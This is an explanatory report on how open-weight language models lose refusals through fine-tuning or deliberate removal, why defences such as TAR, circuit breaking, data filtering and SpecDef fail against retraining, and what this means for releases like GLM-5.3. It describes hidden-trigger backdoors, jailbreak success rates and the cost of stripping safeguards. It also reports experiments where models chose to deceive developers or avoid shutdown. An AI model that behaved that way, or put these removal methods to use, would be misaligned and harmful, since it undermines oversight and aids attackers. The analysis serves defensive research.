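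Other results suggest that safety training can be lost through several mechanisms. Emergent misalignment leaves refusals mostly in place. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights on thousands of examples can erode general knowledge along with refusals, which looks like ordinary forgetting. Deliberate removal may also work in more than one way. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* examined which words Gemma-2-9B's layers favoured while it processed one harmful request. Hesitation had replaced apologies after one removal method, and harmful content had replaced them after another. One request is weak evidence, but such a difference would help explain why the same repair worked after some removal methods and failed after others.

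Deliberate and accidental loss of refusals most likely share a final step, even though different kinds of training lead to it. But most of this evidence compares models before and after training, which does not show what caused the change. A stronger test would take a repair that restores refusals after harmless fine-tuning and apply it, unchanged, to models that lost the same share of their refusals through harmful training.

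None of this makes accidental loss inverse alignment in the strict sense. When Bach and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data, the models moved only part of the way back towards their pre-trained versions, and a model can lose its refusals without moving back any further.

### What to retest after adapting a model

An organisation that adapts a model should repeat its safety tests on the exact version it will deploy, using the same requests, judge and number of tries as before. Compressing a model to save memory, or merging it with another, also changes its weights, so the final tests should come after those steps. Each new training run also needs its own tests, even if the data are the same, because scores can differ by many points between runs by chance alone.

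A short list of test requests can miss a real change. If a model answers 20% of harmful requests, the standard error with 30 requests is about 7 percentage points. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* used 288, which would reduce it to about 2.4. The list should also cover subjects well beyond the product's own. In the 2023 tests, harmless fine-tuning consistently did more damage in some areas than in others, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the worst affected. An average across areas can hide these differences.

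The test should also cover general abilities and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Those requests are especially useful after a repair because they show whether the model has become overcautious. Testing at several points during training helps show when a problem began, but a good result halfway through doesn't guarantee that the model will stay safe. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that safety in Qwen3-8B declined slowly at first and then collapsed.

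If the training data contain bad advice, faulty code or another model's output, the organisation should check answers to ordinary questions for deception, flattery and other bad behaviour, as well as running refusal tests. It should score each behaviour separately. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions that most studies use. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Some questions should imitate the format of the training data, because Betley and colleagues found more misalignment with such questions.

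An organisation that holds the weights can also use a probe trained on the original model. The probe reads the activations just before the reply, which takes one forward pass per request and needs no judge. Within each family of fine-tuned versions, the probe's scores ranked the versions fairly well by how much their refusals had weakened. But the same score means different things in different models, so the probe can't replace testing the replies.

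Retesting is better at finding accidental damage than sabotage. In one experiment in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, a model with a hidden trigger gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests when the trigger was present, but to only 4.2% of plain requests, so it might pass an ordinary check. An organisation that starts from a model somebody else has altered therefore needs to know where the model came from, as well as retest it.

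## Can safety training be made hard to reverse?

Developers can slow the loss of safety training, but no published defence reliably stops someone who has the weights and tries several ways of retraining the model. The most durable approach so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, but this does little to protect the refusals, honesty and other behaviours that inverse alignment undoes.

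Defences act at four points in a model's life:

| Stage | What the defence does | Who applies it | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | leaves out dangerous knowledge or adds examples of good behaviour | the developer | remains in the weights |
| Safety training | prepares the model for tampering or disrupts its processing of harmful text | the developer | remains in the weights, but retraining can wear it away |
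| Later fine-tuning | picks safer examples or limits how far the model moves | whoever adapts the model | works only if that person wants it to |
| Repair | teaches the model to refuse again | whoever adapts the model | works only if that person wants it to |

Careful fine-tuning and repair suit an organisation that wants to keep its model safe, but an attacker with a downloaded copy will skip them. Only defences added during pre-training and safety training can help against attackers. Safety training can include varied wordings of refusals and practice at refusing with the base model's activations. More ambitious methods aim to make the weights themselves resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

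### Rehearsing the attack

The best-known method of this kind is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). Meta-learning usually looks for weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. TAR adapts it to find weights that make harmful tasks hard to learn.

The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, then repeats a cycle several hundred times. In each cycle, the developer simulates a short fine-tuning attack on the current model, measures how unsafe the attacked version has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would do less damage. The goal is to find the weights θ that minimise

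$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]\;+\;\lambda_{\text{retain}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and 𝔼 is the average over the simulated attacks. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked model is still safe, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the original still works normally. The two λs set the balance between these aims. The second loss is itself a sum, averaged over harmless texts x:

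$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x)+\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{0}(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual error in predicting the next token. The other term is the squared distance between the model's activations $h_\theta$ and its activations before TAR began, $h_0$.

An exact calculation would have to trace how each starting weight affects every step of the simulated attack, which takes a lot of compute. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. For example, if an attack adds 0.3 to a weight, and the attacked model would be safer if that weight ended up slightly lower, TAR lowers the starting weight slightly, as if the attack would still add 0.3.

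The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. An older approach maximised the attacker's prediction error. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this training made the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they therefore rewarded high entropy, so that the attacked model spreads its predictions over many tokens. This eventually hindered the simulated attacker at every step. For refusals, they used a preference loss that favours a refusal over a harmful answer.

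They tested knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions whose subjects are related to weapons but whose answers are fairly harmless in themselves. Guessing gives 25%. These are the percentages of correct answers for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, averaged over two dozen or more fine-tuning attacks:

| Subject | No defence | Best rival defence, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
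|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR's impressive results concern knowledge. It did much less to protect refusals, which are what inverse alignment removes. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. Even before any attack, TAR lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3, a large drop.

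### Disrupting harmful representations

Other defences target the activations that harmful text produces. Circuit breaking, also known as representation rerouting, trains a LoRA add-on to leave activations on harmless text unchanged while turning those on harmful text at right angles to their original direction, so that later layers can no longer use the information they carried. Representation noising makes the activations for harmful text look random. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations to provoke bad outputs and trains the model to behave well anyway.

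These methods can work well while the weights stay unchanged. But in tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time against a circuit-broken model after fine-tuning, more often than against the ordinary chat model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that circuit breaking quickly stopped suppressing biology knowledge even when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text. Scrambling the activations evidently leaves the knowledge easy enough to recover that unrelated training can bring it back.

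### Thousands of examples or hundreds of steps?

Papers on new defences often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best ones last only around several hundred training steps. Longer-lasting defences tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

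Part of this gap may come from measuring attacks in different units. A training step usually processes a batch of examples. With 16 examples in a batch, 300 steps cover 4,800 examples, so "thousands of examples" and "hundreds of steps" can describe the same attack.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, avoid the problem by counting training steps for every defence. They retrained models with ten earlier defences, at several learning rates, until the models answered 60% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The undefended Llama model needed between 10 and 93 steps. TAR withstood all 510 steps of the test at the lowest learning rate, but failed after 66 to 126 steps at the other four. At those four rates it made retraining take roughly three to seven times as long, which is a real but small obstacle. Every other defence also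 failed at one or more learning rates. TamperBench, using a different test, likewise found that most defences gave little protection, and Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that simple, well-known attacks can defeat current defences.

A defence can look stronger in its developers' own tests even when they are honest. Tamirisa and colleagues tried up to 26 attacks, far more than earlier studies. They chose many early on and added others that had broken intermediate versions of TAR. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, but it means that the attacks in the final test had already shaped the method. Even so, TAR was weaker against LoRA-style fine-tuning and against some learning rates not used in its simulated attacks. The developers showed that they could patch particular weaknesses, but doing so requires knowing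 about them first.

An average score can hide such weaknesses. Suppose that 24 attacks leave a model's score at 28% and two raise it to 65%. The average is about 31%, close to what guessing would give, yet an attacker needs only one attack that works. Evaluators should therefore judge a defence by its worst result, as in the TamperBench tests.

There are also too many possible attacks to test them all. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack's result can change with the training data, learning rate, training method and number of steps, and that no existing set of tests covers every kind of tampering. Developers can test only a few combinations, and a defence that survives those may fail against a small variation.

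### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learned something, an attacker can't get it by removing a safeguard and has to teach it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text about the biology that WMDP covers.

A program searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed. The stricter version of the filter removed all the rest. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and kept those it classified as harmless, which roughly halved the amount removed there. The researchers replaced what they removed, so every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

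The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge. When the filtered models judged each possible answer to a biology question without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the biology knowledge, since the models had learned little of it in the first place. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pre-training could withstand.

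Rosati and colleagues got a less favourable result. In their retest, a model with the stricter filter resisted for 510 steps at one learning rate but reached 60% on the standard WMDP test after about 126 steps at a higher one. The two findings are hard to compare. O'Brien and colleagues had stopped training their models once the unfiltered version reached 50% on that test, so 60% is higher than even the unfiltered model's score. Always choosing the longest answer also scores 46% on the standard test, and O'Brien and colleagues left out the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Some of the rise in the retest may therefore come from learning how to take the test rather than learning biology. But the retest shows that a model that resists 10,000 steps of training in one set of conditions may not resist in another.

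A more basic limit of filtering is that a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that experts could answer from memory but others could answer only after reading a particular passage. The filtered models did well when given the passage. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and the passage.

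How much this matters depends on the task. If a short passage contains the whole answer, as in these questions, a person could read it without the model's help. On a long project, the user would have to know what to look for and whether to trust it. Human experts search their own field better than novices do. Casper and colleagues expect the same of models, but they know of no direct test on large models.

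How far the method extends to other subjects is also uncertain. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filters work better on whole scientific fields than on narrow topics. They note that filtering the training data for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective. Cybersecurity may be harder still, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. All the results in *Deep Ignorance* come from multiple-choice tests of fairly small models without chat training.

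O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the same biology to the training data. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

### Missing knowledge and bad intentions

The same approach has not worked for behaviour. When other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of the pre-training data, the models they then safety-trained were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of one such filtered model and found no consistent improvement in resistance to tampering.

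O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that the difference depends on what the model has to learn. A technical fact is precise and occurs in a small share of documents, so removing those documents keeps the model from learning it. Rudeness or willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on any particular fact, so a model can pick it up from countless ordinary texts or from being trained to do what users ask. Some exposure to bad behaviour may even help a model recognise and avoid it. This hypothesis fits the results for both kinds of filtering.

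Filtering doesn't prevent inverse alignment. Someone could still remove a filtered model's refusals and return it to nearly its base state, but the base model would know less about the filtered subject. If that subject were biological weapons, the model would agree to help with one but do it badly. It would still be able to write afraudulent letter or a cruel message competently.

### Putting alignment into pre-training

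A base model might also start out better behaved. *Alignment Pretraining* describes an experiment on models with 6.9 billion weights each. Researchers wrote millions of articles, stories and other texts about an AI in a difficult situation, and added them to the training data, where they made up about 1% of the total. In the texts for one model the AI does the right thing, and in those for another it does the wrong thing. The researchers tested the models on 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown.

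The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time in situations that the documents covered. The good examples lowered that rate to 9%, and the bad ones raised it to 51%. In situations that the documents didn't cover, the good examples lowered the rate from 40% to 6%. Merely removing text about AI lowered the rate for the covered situations only to 31%.

The researchers then gave every model the same supervised and preference training, modelled on that of Olmo 3. The differences shrank but didn't disappear. These are the rates of misaligned choices afterwards, for situations that the documents covered:

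| Extra documents | When the model saw them | Tokens of extra documents | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 35% |
| AI behaving well | throughout | 5.5 billion | 13% |
| AI behaving well | at the very end of base training | 0.5 billion | 15% |
| AI behaving badly | throughout | 5.5 billion | 27% |
| AI behaving badly | at the very end of base training | 0.5 billion | 46% |

The researchers cite elasticity as a reason to expect pre-training to have a lasting effect, and the good examples did have one. But Ji and colleagues attribute pre-training's influence to the volume of its data, and volume doesn't explain the results in this table well. A tenth as many good examples worked nearly as well when they came last. The bad examples did lasting harm only when they came last. Ten times as many bad examples, spread throughout base training, produced a model that ended up better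 behaved than one trained with no extra documents. The order of the data clearly mattered, which the compression theory doesn't allow for.

The experiment is still a poor test of whether models' behaviour is elastic, because nobody tried to reverse what the models had already learned. The later safety training dealt mostly with harmful requests and toxic language, not with deception or the pursuit of power, so it hardly changed what they had learned about those subjects. A proper test would train the model given good examples and the ordinary model to the same level of alignment, then train both in the opposite direction on the same data. If models return to their pre-training behaviour, the one given good examples should settle at a lower rate of misalignment.

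The paper also reports that the benefit survived harmless fine-tuning, as expected from elasticity, but the good examples didn't prevent emergent misalignment. They may help preserve good behaviour through ordinary fine-tuning without protecting a model from data that push it towards bad behaviour.

### Choosing safer data for later fine-tuning

Organisations that adapt someone else's model can't redo its pre-training, but they can choose their own training examples carefully. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (April 2026) computed the gradient of each training example and kept the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest to the middle of the range in size. This excluded the examples with the largest gradients, which were the most damaging. Examples with the smallest gradients were the safest, but the models learned slightly less from them.

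The study took three chat models through four fine-tuning tasks in a row: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. These are the percentages of harmful requests that the models answered, averaged over the four stages:

| Model | All examples | Random fifth | Fifth with medium gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 |
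| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 |

Training on less data does less damage anyway, but the comparison with a random fifth shows that this accounts for only part of the improvement. Performance on the tasks stayed about the same for Llama and improved for both Qwen models. Two alternatives did little for Qwen2.5-7B. A penalty for moving away from the aligned model left the rate at 33.5%, and a cap on the size of the gradients left it at 31.2%. The result for the cap suggests that the choice of examples matters, not just the size of the changes they cause.

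The damaging examples were mostly short-answer tasks, such as classification, whose one-word answers are very different from a chat model's usual long replies. Large gradients may therefore indicate an unfamiliar format more than harmful content. If so, an organisation might get some of the same protection by rewriting its short-answer examples in the model's usual style, though the study didn't test this.

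None of this restrains an attacker, who could use the same measurements to pick the most damaging examples.

### Is there a limit to how much a developer can slow retraining?

Most tamper-resistant training aims to make harmful fine-tuning take longer. Rosati and colleagues asked how far that can go. They start from known results about how many steps a training method needs. For a smooth, bowl-shaped problem and the best method that uses only gradients, the number of steps k that guarantees a good result is about

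$$k=\sqrt{\frac{2L\,d^2}{\epsilon}}-1$$

where d is the distance from the current weights to the best ones, ε is the error that remains acceptable, and L measures the curvature, or how abruptly the slope of the error changes as the weights move. High curvature forces small steps, because a large one overshoots. If L becomes 10,000 times as large, training takes about 100 times as many steps. Language models are not bowl-shaped problems, but for them too the known bounds grow with L.

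A defender could try to increase either the distance d or the curvature L. The distance is hard to increase, because the weights an attacker wants usually lie close to the ones the model already has. Filtering the pre-training data might be an exception, since a model that lacks the relevant knowledge starts further from those weights. Curvature is easier to change. Rosati and colleagues built a defence called SpecDef, which rescales parts of the model by very large factors and adds layers that cancel the effect. The model's answers stay almost exactly the same, but attempts to fine-tune it soon break it. In their tests, when the rescaling was strong enough, fine-tuning broke an 8-billion-weight model at every learning rate they tried.

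They then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can make fast training possible again by enlarging the model, and that the necessary enlargement grows far more slowly than the strength of the defence. In a test on a small model, making the defence 100 times as strong raised the size the attacker needed from about four times that of the defended model to only about ten times. Under fairly standard assumptions about how networks are built, the result applies to any defence that relies on raising the curvature, not just SpecDef, but it doesn't apply to defences that work differently, such as leaving knowledge out of the model.

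A tenfold increase in size would still deter people with little money or skill. Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish safety when nobody is trying to break the model from security against deliberate attacks. They think such defences could help prevent accidental loss of safety training. But SpecDef currently blocks all fine-tuning, including the ordinary adaptation that is one of the main reasons to use an open-weight model. The researchers hope later versions will block only training on particular kinds of data.

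### What the defences cost

| Defence | Cost in ordinary ability | Cost in computing |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 10.6 points of general knowledge on average | hundreds of cycles of simulated attacks |
| Circuit breaking | small | training of a LoRA add-on |
| Filtering pre-training data | none found on unrelated subjects | up to 2,880 GPU-hours, plus training a new model |
| Alignment data in pre-training | 2 to 4 points on average over seven tests | about 1% more training data, plus writing the documents |
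| Safer examples in fine-tuning | little or none | 51% more computing during fine-tuning |
| SpecDef | mostly a point or less, but no further training | seconds for a model with 20 billion weights |

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% of the calculations needed to train the model. But the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, which is up to 2,880 GPU-hours. *Alignment Pretraining* gives about 20,000 GPU-hours for a complete training run of a model of the same size, or $35,000 at $1.75 per hour. The filter may therefore have added up to 14% to the machine time, or around $5,000. A developer can reuse the filtered data for later models, which would lower the cost per model.

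Adding good examples at the end of base training is much cheaper. The extra stage used a billion tokens, which would cost less than $100 at the same rates, not counting the cost of writing the documents. It lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 53% to 47%, a larger drop than the average.

Computing is also cheap for an attacker. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took 17 hours on two GPUs, or about $60 at $1.75 per GPU-hour, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to get. The WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and producing truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. Nobody yet knows how good such data would have to be. The need for it also hinders only attackers who want to teach the model something it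 doesn't know, since removing refusals takes just a few hundred examples.

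## What does reversibility mean for the release of open-weight models?

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to assume that somebody will remove its refusals, since removal is cheap and no published defence reliably prevents it. The released version's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that release is safe. The risk depends more on what the model can do once it stops refusing, and how much that adds to what people could already do with other tools. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b added little in 2025, but GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights came out in August 2026, probably added substantially in one field, cyberattacks.

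### What publishing the weights changes

Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could do because the model runs on its own servers. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Withdrawing the file would have made the model harder to get, but existing copies would have kept working.

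A developer that learns to make refusals harder to remove can publish a new version of its model, but it can't update the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who prefers the weaker version can keep it. The safeguards in an open-weight model therefore have to withstand every removal method that people invent while the model is still useful, but before release the developer can only test them against the methods known at the time.

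Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it also can no longer check who uses the model or close the account of someone who misuses it. Casper and colleagues point out that it is hard to find out how widely people use an open-weight model and for what, so both its harms and its benefits are difficult to measure.

Several parties also tend to work on an open-weight model in turn. One person fine-tunes it, another compresses the result, and a company in another country builds a product on it. If the product has weak refusals or a backdoor, it may be impossible to establish who introduced the fault or whether it was deliberate.

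### Does cheap reversal make an audited model unsafe?

Ji and colleagues write that developers of powerful open models currently rely on safety alignment and rigorous audits to make release responsible. They argue that if advanced inverse alignment became feasible, people could return even a carefully audited model to its pre-alignment state at minimal cost. Harmful help would then be much easier to get, which would upset the balance between attackers and defenders. They conclude that developers need alignment that survives fine-tuning.

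Whether the claim about audits holds depends on what the auditors measure. If they count how often the released model refuses, someone can invalidate their result within days by removing the refusals. OpenAI instead tested copies of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused, so removing the refusals can't invalidate that kind of audit. It can still become outdated if someone finds a better way to train the model for harm or connects it to better tools.

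A weaker version of Ji and colleagues' claim about how easily alignment can be reversed is true, and it is enough for their argument. Nobody has shown that a few examples can return a commercial model exactly to its pre-alignment state. But removing most of its refusals is far easier, and people already do it routinely.

Restoring a model exactly to its state before safety training might not help an attacker much. The developers of Llama, Qwen and Olmo publish base models as well as aligned ones, so anyone who wants the earlier version can download it. A chat model altered to undo its safety training is more useful than a base model because it still follows instructions.

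The last step, from easier access to an upset balance between attackers and defenders, is the least certain. It holds only if many people who want to do harm couldn't previously get a model to help them, and if that help changes what they can achieve. Defenders can use the same weights, and Ji and colleagues also credit open release with letting the technical community find and fix vulnerabilities quickly. Whether attackers gain more than defenders is an empirical question that can't be answered from the properties of fine-tuning.

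### How far have altered models spread?

Altered models are easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed. Many were still there in November. Some creators advertised their models specifically for cyberattacks.

The figure of 6,500 counts uploads, not distinct models or users. The same altered model may appear several times in different sizes and file formats, and thousands of the uploads may be models too small to help anyone do much. But the count leaves out altered models that lack those tags, are hosted on other sites or were never shared. It also leaves out models that lost their refusals by accident, since their owners would have no reason to tag them.

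A tag also doesn't prove that the removal worked. One creator claims that an altered version of GLM-5.3 refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests, but that figure comes from the creator's own tests. The experiments on deliberate removal also showed that two models with equally low refusal rates can differ greatly in how well they still work.

The count therefore shows that removal has become common and that people without the skill to do it can get the result ready-made, but it doesn't measure harm. The evidence of harm is clearer for images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, which shows that people will adapt open weights for serious abuse on a large scale. But an image generator produces the harmful material itself, while a language model usually gives help that someone still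 has to act on.

### What GLM-5.3 can do

The Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI in China) trained its model GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities.

An attacker needs more than a vulnerability. An exploit is a program that uses a vulnerability to make the target do what the attacker wants, and it is usually much harder to produce. On September 29, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic published Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given that model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*,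 gives the counts:

| Task | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Build a complete exploit for a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Take full control of a program from an open-source project | 4 of 100 tasks | 6 of 100 tasks |

GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of attempts at the first task and Mythos Preview in 13.7%. Even if all the attempts were independent, the sampling error on that difference would be about 2.3 percentage points, so the test doesn't show which model is better. A success rate of one in eight is still useful to an attacker, who can easily automate repeated attempts and can usually tell whether an exploit worked.

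GLM-5.3 succeeded only four times on the second task, but its predecessor GLM-5.2 scored zero, as did Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. In a separate trial, a researcher had GLM-5.3 look for bugs in a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

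Carrying out a whole attack remains harder. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though counting any attack completed at least once is a generous standard because it ignores how many attempts failed.

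Anthropic also tested how willing the model was to help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Stokel-Walker reports that after the researchers removed the model's safety restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Vonk puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200.

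The 12% measures ability, while the 100% comes from a different test and measures willingness. Removing the safeguards didn't teach GLM-5.3 to write exploits, so an altered copy that agrees to every request will still fail to write most of the exploits it is asked for.

Removal also changed little for this model. If simple prompting already works at least 64% of the time, an altered copy can raise compliance by at most 36 percentage points, assuming the two sets of tests are comparable. An attacker who keeps trying can close much of that gap without changing any weights. Removal makes the biggest difference to models that refuse well, as gpt-oss-120b did on biology questions.

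Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had a commercial interest in the result. But its account of the model's ability agrees with that of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which on September 17 also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The comparison of safeguards doesn't show that Claude's safety training would hold up any better if its weights were published. Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls, where filters can back up the model's own refusals, and those filters wouldn't protect published weights.

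### How long does the closed models' lead last?

A company that keeps its best model closed gives defenders some time before an equally capable model becomes available to everyone. Several groups have tried to measure that time.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by looking for the first day when a publicly available closed model had reached an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matches that model with earlier closed ones on the agency's own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), does the same for hacking ability alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of software task that open and closed models can complete, and gives an average lag in general ability from the research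 group Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open model | general | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3, 2026 |
| Raschka, best American open model | general | 175 days at release, 177 days on December 3, 2026 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | general | about 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
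| Epoch AI's average, given by Mozilla | general | about 4 months |
| Mozilla | long software tasks | about 4.4 months |

The estimates differ partly because the lag depends on the date. It grows by a day every day until a new open model comes out, then drops. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, rose from 64 to 93 days although neither model changed. The AISI figures suggest that the lag in hacking has shortened from the 6 to 10 months the institute measured through most of 2025.

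All these comparisons use closed models that were available to the public or to the testers. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The lag therefore measures the time between access to a closed model and access to an open-weight model with similar scores, not how far one group of laboratories trails another.

For exploit building, the gap between a closed model and an open one with similar ability was four to five months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of a comparable model around the end of August. In the meantime, according to Fasano and colleagues, organisations with access to Anthropic's model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The lead helps only to the extent that maintainers can write fixes, and users install them, before an equivalent open model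 appears.

### Are attackers using altered models?

Casper and colleagues cite research that identified open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. This is evidence that some people intend to misuse open models, but it doesn't show how many attacks these models have helped with or whether those attacks succeeded.

Not every attacker needs a copy with the safety training removed, since simple techniques often get past the safeguards of the original GLM-5.3. Even a full count of attacks made with open models would therefore not show how many depended on removing the safety training.

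A model's price may matter as much as its ability. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 rivalled leading closed models as an agent while costing roughly half as much to run. At half the price, an attacker with a fixed budget can try twice as many targets, even if the attacks are of a familiar kind.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects a deeper change across the whole economy of criminal hacking. That economy includes specialists who sell access, move money and trade in tools, and Saxe argues that no single task holds it back. A model that criminals run privately could help with all of these tasks, without a company watching. On this view, an open model could matter more to criminals than a somewhat stronger one that few people are allowed to use. The argument is plausible, but it is a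 prediction, without measurements of what criminals have done with such models.

### A worked example of marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is how much more harm people would do with it than without it. This differs from the total harm someone could do with the model, because some of that harm would happen anyway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to carry out a certain kind of attack. A hundred of them are skilled and could remove a model's safeguards themselves, and the other 900 couldn't. Each tries once:

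| Situation | Skilled people who succeed | Unskilled people who succeed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 40% | 2% | 58 |
| Weights released, but nobody shares altered copies | 50% | 3% | 77 |
| Weights released, and altered copies are easy to find | 50% | 6% | 104 |

Of the 104 attacks made with the model's help, 58 would have succeeded without it, so the marginal risk is 46 attacks. The release alone accounts for 19 of those, and the sharing of altered copies for 27. A common defence of sharing is that skilled attackers could remove the safety training themselves. In this example that is correct, but it leaves out most of the added harm. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made the same distinction to Stokel-Walker between determined criminals who strip a model's safety training themselves and the distribution of stripped models to everyone.

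The release would add no successful attacks if an equally capable open model, with altered copies, were already available, because 104 attacks would succeed without it. Defenders could also use the new model to repair flaws. If those repairs cut every attacker's chance of success by 44%, the total would return to 58.

The marginal risk from GLM-5.3 depends on what people could otherwise have used. Mythos Preview was about as good at building exploits, but most attackers had no access to it. GLM-5.2, the same company's best earlier open-weight model, had failed all of the harder exploitation tasks. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have given the public an ability that no earlier open model offered to the same degree. However, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the bugs that advanced models find, often at lower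 cost. That reduces the marginal risk from skilled attackers more than from unskilled ones, and it concerns finding bugs, not building exploits.

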